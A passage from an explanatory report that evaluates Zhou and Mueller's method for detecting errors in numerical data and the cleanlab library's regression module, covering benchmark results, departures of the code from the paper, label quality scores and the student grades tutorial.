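Those figures also contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that their method greatly outperforms the residual where corruption is severe. The gains on Wikipedia, which has by far the most errors, were modest, and the largest gains came from two datasets with error rates of 5% to 7%.

The models trained on clean data may have scored correct rows that they had also trained on. According to the preprint, they were trained on the uncorrupted part of the same dataset that they later scored. Any overlap would make the correct rows' residuals too small, so the errors would stand out more than in new data. Zhou and colleagues state elsewhere that all their residuals are out-of-sample, which would rule this out, but they don't explain how they split the rows in this experiment.

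### Results when the training data contain the errors

For the contaminated setting, Zhou and colleagues report results for LightGBM only. They filtered each dataset with each score in turn, refitted the model and measured AUPRC.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Residual | Arithmetic score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Metaphor novelty | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
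| Stack Exchange politeness | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia politeness | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Telomere | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The arithmetic score beat the residual by 0.03 to 0.05 on three datasets. The large gains on Air CO and metaphor novelty, seen when the models were trained on clean data, disappeared, and every score did about as well as a random ranking on those two datasets. The small gains that remained are not due only to the scores, because a different set of points was removed for each score before the refit.

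Air CO's errors are probably systematic, like the faulty thermometer's, so the model can learn the sensor's drift. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, describes the same problem with class labels. The label errors were frequent and followed consistent patterns, so a classifier trained on them gave the wrong labels high probability, and confident learning missed the errors.

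For metaphor novelty, Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 and an AUPRC of 0.09 for the arithmetic score, which cannot both be right. In 1,000 rows with about 65 errors, an AUROC of 0.94 means that an average of 56 correct values rank above each error. If all the errors ranked directly below those 56 values, the AUPRC would be 0.34, and no other arrangement would bring it much below 0.33. The AUROC is probably the wrong figure. The three AUROC values for metaphor novelty, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94, are the same as those for Stack Exchange, so someone may have copied them.

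Readers of Cleanlab's blog post, *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model*, could easily mistake gains from training on clean data for gains from training on data with errors. The post describes running the algorithm on the low-quality version of each dataset and using the reference values only to check the answers, then charts percentage gains in AUPRC for four types of model. In the paper, only the experiment with clean training data has such results, so the chart almost certainly shows gains that a user without clean training data shouldn't expect.

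### Did the filter remove the right values?

The error rates before and after filtering show how many of the removed values were wrong. These are the results for the arithmetic score:

| Dataset | True error rate | Share of data removed | Errors among removed values | Share of all errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air CO | 5.1% | 7.0% | 8% | 11% |
| Metaphor novelty | 6.6% | 18.0% | 9% | 25% |
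| Stack Exchange politeness | 11.9% | 5.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Wikipedia politeness | 23.0% | 24.0% | 56% | 58% |
| Telomere | 4.7% | 18.0% | 26% | 99% |

The share of data that the procedure removes is a poor estimate of the error rate. On the telomere data, the procedure removed 16% to 22%, depending on the score, which is at least three times the actual error rate. On the Stack Exchange data, it removed only 3% to 5%. The telomere excess probably comes from using R² to choose the percentage to remove. Once the errors are gone, removing some correct values barely affects predictions of a simple simulated relationship, so small fluctuations in R² can determine which percentage is chosen.

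Zhou and colleagues compared their filter with RANSAC (random sample consensus), a method from 1981. RANSAC repeatedly fits a model to a random subset of the data, counts the points within a fixed distance of the predictions, and keeps the largest such group. By default, the scikit-learn version bases that distance on the spread of the response, regardless of how well the model fits. This version removed 72% of the Stack Exchange data and 44% of the metaphor data, but only 0.6% of the telomere data.

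RANSAC was therefore even worse at estimating the number of errors, but the final rankings were about equally good. In 12 comparisons, using three scores on each of the four datasets where RANSAC ran, Zhou and colleagues' filter and RANSAC each had the higher AUPRC five times, and they tied twice. On the telomere dataset, the arithmetic score's AUPRC was 0.83 after the filter removed 18% of the data and 0.80 after RANSAC removed almost nothing. The benchmark has no matching results without filtering, so it can't show how much the filter improves a ranking of real data.

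As further evidence for filtering, Zhou and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the model's prediction error on all five datasets. They don't say whether they included the removed points when measuring the error after filtering. If they didn't, part of the fall is automatic. With normal residuals, deleting the largest 18% would by itself cut the sum of squared errors by 62%. The arithmetic score removed 18% of the data from both metaphor novelty and telomere, where the reported falls were 53% and 54%. On Stack Exchange, the error fell by 68% after 5% of the data was removed. That is well above the 28% fall that normal residuals would give, but a few very large errors could explain the difference.

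## What does the cleanlab library compute, and how does it differ from the paper?

The cleanlab library divides each residual by an estimate of uncertainty, as in the paper. But it estimates the uncertainty differently, and it uses the plain residual to set how many values to flag. Zhou and Mueller's benchmark results are for the published method, so the library could do better or worse.

### Running the code

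Regression support arrived in version 2.5, which piwheels' *cleanlab* page dates to 11 September 2023. Mauck, Northcutt and Mueller, in *cleanlab now supports all major ML tasks*, announced the release and said that the new module had already improved data in Kaggle machine learning competitions, though they gave no details. A user needs only a few lines:

```python
from cleanlab.regression.learn import CleanLearning

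cl = CleanLearning(model)
issues = cl.find_label_issues(X, y)
cl.fit(X, y, label_issues=issues)
```

Here `model` is any regression model that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. `find_label_issues` returns a table with the recorded value, the prediction, a label quality score and a yes-or-no flag for every row. `fit` then deletes the flagged rows and trains the model on the rest. If the user doesn't choose a model, the library uses linear regression, which is a poor choice when the relationship is curved.

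### From residuals to flags

The steps below follow Cleanlab's source code as of January 2026. Its current documentation, *regression.learn*, lists the same default settings.

1. Predict every value by five-fold cross-validation, sort the rows by the size of their residuals and compute R².
2. Remove the 1% of rows with the largest residuals, cross-validate on the rest, and compute R² over the whole dataset. Do the same for 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.
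3. Try finer steps between the best of these shares and its neighbours. Let k be the share with the highest R².
4. If removing that share gives no higher R² than removing nothing, set k to zero.
5. Cross-validate once more without the share k of rows that had the largest residuals in step 1, and compute new residuals for all rows.
6. Estimate the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties, and divide each new residual by their sum.
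7. Convert the results to label quality scores and flag the share k of rows with the lowest scores.

With the default settings, this takes 50 model fits plus five for every share in the finer search. Only 15 of these fits are for estimating the uncertainties, because the code does that once, after the search.

Step 4 allows the library to flag no rows, whereas the paper's procedure always flags at least 1% of them. The library can still flag rows in an error-free table. Each R² comes from a new random split of the data, and the code compares a single R² for the full table with the best of several for the reduced tables, so removing rows can produce a higher score by chance. The code also predicts each removed row with the average of five copies of the model, but each remaining row with only one copy. Averaged predictions are usually a little more accurate, which gives removal another small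 advantage.

The code may flag different rows in step 7 from the ones it left out in step 5. It selects the same number of rows in both steps, but it ranks them by the original residuals in step 5 and by the adjusted residuals, which account for uncertainty, in step 7. The estimated number of errors therefore comes from a ranking that ignores uncertainty.

### Where the code departs from the paper

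| | Paper | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking used to choose how many rows to remove | Veracity score | Plain residual |
| Smallest share it can flag | 1% | 0% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Spread of predictions from bootstrap samples | Spread of predictions from repeated two-fold cross-validation, plus those from step 5 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Predicted size of the residual, separately for each point | One number for the whole dataset |
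| Score | Arithmetic or geometric | Arithmetic only |

The change to aleatoric uncertainty matters most. Suppose that correct final scores typically miss the prediction by 8 points for students who failed an exam and by 2 points for everyone else, and that the epistemic uncertainty is zero. With the paper's method, a residual of 8 gives an arithmetic score of 1 for a student who failed an exam and 4 for any other student. The library uses the same aleatoric uncertainty for every student. If it is 3, both students get 2.7. The library's aleatoric term therefore can't account for some regions being noisier than others, which is one of the two purposes of the paper's scores. The epistemic term may partly compensate, because predictions from flexible models also tend to vary more where the data are noisy.

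The library's single number for aleatoric uncertainty is also a questionable measure of noise. The paper's second model predicts the absolute size of the residual. The library's second model predicts the signed residual, and the code then takes the standard deviation of those predictions across the dataset. If the first model has captured every pattern in the data, its signed residuals average zero everywhere. An ideal second model would then predict zero for every row, giving an aleatoric uncertainty of zero however noisy the response is. In practice, a flexible model will fit some of the noise and give a larger number. With linear regression, the default, the result can be close to zero in a large table. The documentation describes the calculation as predicting the standard deviation of the errors, but the code computes the standard deviation of the predicted errors.

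If the aleatoric uncertainty is too small, the ranking depends heavily on the epistemic estimate. Suppose two rows both have a residual of 5, with epistemic estimates of 0.5 and 2. With an aleatoric uncertainty of 8, their adjusted residuals are similar, at 0.59 and 0.50. With an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, they are 10 and 2.5, so a chance error in the epistemic estimate can move a correct value far up the list.

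To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the library splits the full dataset into random halves, trains a copy of the model on each half and predicts the other half. It does this five times, includes the prediction from step 5 as a sixth, and takes the standard deviation of the six predictions for each row. The `n_boot` setting controls the number of repetitions, but the code draws no bootstrap samples. Random halves are a reasonable replacement for them because, for a simple average, both give almost the same expected spread. Random halves also ensure that no copy has trained on the value it predicts, whereas a bootstrap sample contains any given row about 63% of the time.

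However, the five repetitions include the suspected errors, while the paper recommends re-estimating the uncertainties on the filtered data. Suppose an error pulls all five predictions for a row to the same wrong value, and the step 5 prediction, made without the suspected errors, is 10 points away. The standard deviation of the six predictions is then 3.7 points, which makes the error look less suspicious.

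Users can avoid some of these problems by passing their own uncertainty for each row to `find_label_issues`. They could fit a model to the absolute residuals, as the paper does, or supply the denominator of the geometric score. Setting `n_boot` to zero instead gives every row the same denominator, so the final ranking is the ranking by residual.

### What the label quality score means

The library converts each adjusted residual into a label quality score with the formula

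exp(−adjusted residual / median adjusted residual).

A value that equals its prediction scores 1. A row with the median adjusted residual scores exp(−1) (about 0.37), one with twice the median scores 0.14, and one with three times the median scores 0.05. Half of the rows in any dataset, even a clean one, therefore score below about 0.37.

In an error-free dataset with normally distributed adjusted residuals, about 4% of the values would score below 0.05, so a score of 0.05 does not mean that a value has a 5% chance of being correct. Comparing scores before and after a clean-up is also misleading, because the median score will again be about 0.37 if a user deletes the worst rows and reruns the code.

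The division by the median seems to date from version 2.6.1, released in March 2024. According to cleanlab's release notes, the developers rescaled the scores to make them easier to read, without changing the order of the rows. Scores from earlier versions are not comparable with current ones.

### When the user has only predictions

If a model doesn't follow scikit-learn's conventions, or takes too much compute to train dozens of times, the library can work from a single out-of-sample prediction per row. The user passes these predictions to Datalab, the library's tool for checking a dataset for many kinds of problems.

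The default score in this case is OUTRE, which Cleanlab's ranking code computes by treating each row as a point in a plane. One coordinate is the recorded value, measured in standard deviations from the column's average. The other is the signed residual, measured in standard deviations from the average residual and multiplied by five, which gives it more weight. The further a row lies from its nearest neighbours, the lower its score.

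By default, the code uses the nearest half of the dataset as a row's neighbours. If it used only a few neighbours, a cluster of similar errors could go unnoticed because the errors would be close to one another. OUTRE scores correct values as somewhat more suspicious when they are unusually high or low.

Datalab then flags every row whose score is below 5% of the median score, according to Cleanlab's code for that check. This needs no refitting, but the 5% is fixed regardless of how many errors the data seem to contain.

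The user can choose exp(−|residual|) as the score instead of OUTRE, but this is risky with the 5% rule because the results then depend on the response's units. A score falls below 5% of the median score when the absolute residual exceeds its median by more than −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. For marks out of 100, Datalab would flag every student whose absolute residual is more than 3 points above the median. If the teacher recorded the same marks on a scale from 0 to 1, it would flag nobody. OUTRE avoids this problem because it standardizes both coordinates.

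Datalab can also run the full CleanLearning procedure if the user supplies the covariates. If the user supplies predictions too, Datalab uses the predictions and OUTRE unless the user specifies a model.

### The student grades again

Cleanlab's tutorial runs both routes on the student grades in the contaminated setting, with the same type of gradient boosting model. CleanLearning flagged 141 values and the predictions route flagged 50. Both ranked four of the same rows among their five most likely errors, including the one with a final score of 17.4. The tutorial doesn't count how many of the values flagged by each route were real errors, so the difference in totals doesn't show which route is more accurate.

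Deleting the 141 flagged rows and retraining raised R² on a separate test set from 0.838 to 0.926, which cut the unexplained variance by more than half. Not all 141 deletions were necessarily useful. When Cleanlab first published the tutorial, the code flagged 113 values, and deleting those raised R² almost as much, to 0.925.

One of the 141 is the correct score of 73.5 for the student with exam marks of 97, 0 and 94, which received a label quality score of 0.109. The tutorial's output shows that the uncertainty adjustment helped, but too little. This student's residual was 3.2 times as large as that of the first student in the table, whose correct score of 73.3 was not flagged. The estimated uncertainty was only 1.4 times as large, so the adjusted residual was still 2.3 times as large.

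The cut-off was also loose. A score of 0.109 corresponds to an adjusted residual of 2.2 times the median, and if adjusted residuals were normally distributed, about 14% of correct values would exceed that. The adjusted residual for the 17.4 was about 26 times the median. The first version of the tutorial flagged 113 values but not the 73.5, even though the prediction for it was slightly worse, at 62.8 instead of 63.2.

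Cleanlab's *Detecting Issues in Regression Datasets (Erroneous Values in Numerical Data)* runs Cleanlab Studio, the company's more automated commercial product, on the same grades. Studio trained its own models but still flagged the correct score of 73.5, with a severity of 0.985 out of 1, and suggested 62.9 instead. The example code then replaces every flagged value with the suggested one, which would make this student's score wrong. Cleanlab warns readers not to copy that step blindly, and the library's tutorial recommends reviewing the flags by hand.

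Reviewing them matters most for unusual cases such as this one. Another student with nearly the same marks, 97, 0 and 90, has a recorded score of 19.1, which the tutorial treats as a clear error. The code flagged both students. Deleting both rows would remove the error but also a correct example of a student who scored zero on one exam, and the model might then predict such students' scores less accurately.

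### Outside use and maintenance

At least one outside project has built on the regression module. Workbench, a machine learning toolkit from the company SuperCowPowers, includes a wrapper that returns the flags and uncertainty estimates with each row's ID. Its *Cleanlab Models* page describes aleatoric uncertainty as a single value for the whole dataset, which matches the source code. The page explains how to use the module but doesn't test its accuracy. The accuracy figures in the paper, the blog post and the tutorials all come from the method's developers. None of these sources cites an independent test, though one may exist.

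The library remains available, but its development has slowed. The developers released eight versions in 2024, one in 2025 and two in January 2026. The last of these, 2.9.0, came out on 13 January, about two weeks before Northcutt announced the sale to Handshake. It was still the latest version on PyPI, the official index of Python packages, in mid-November. In July, Cleanlab's GitHub page listed the code as public and did not mark it as archived.

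TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* reports that Handshake bought the company mainly to hire its people, and that nine employees moved to its research organization. In a letter about the sale, Northcutt promised to move the library from the AGPL, which can require companies to publish their own modifications, to the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. He wrote that the team's "singular focus" was now leading Handshake's research on data for training AI models.
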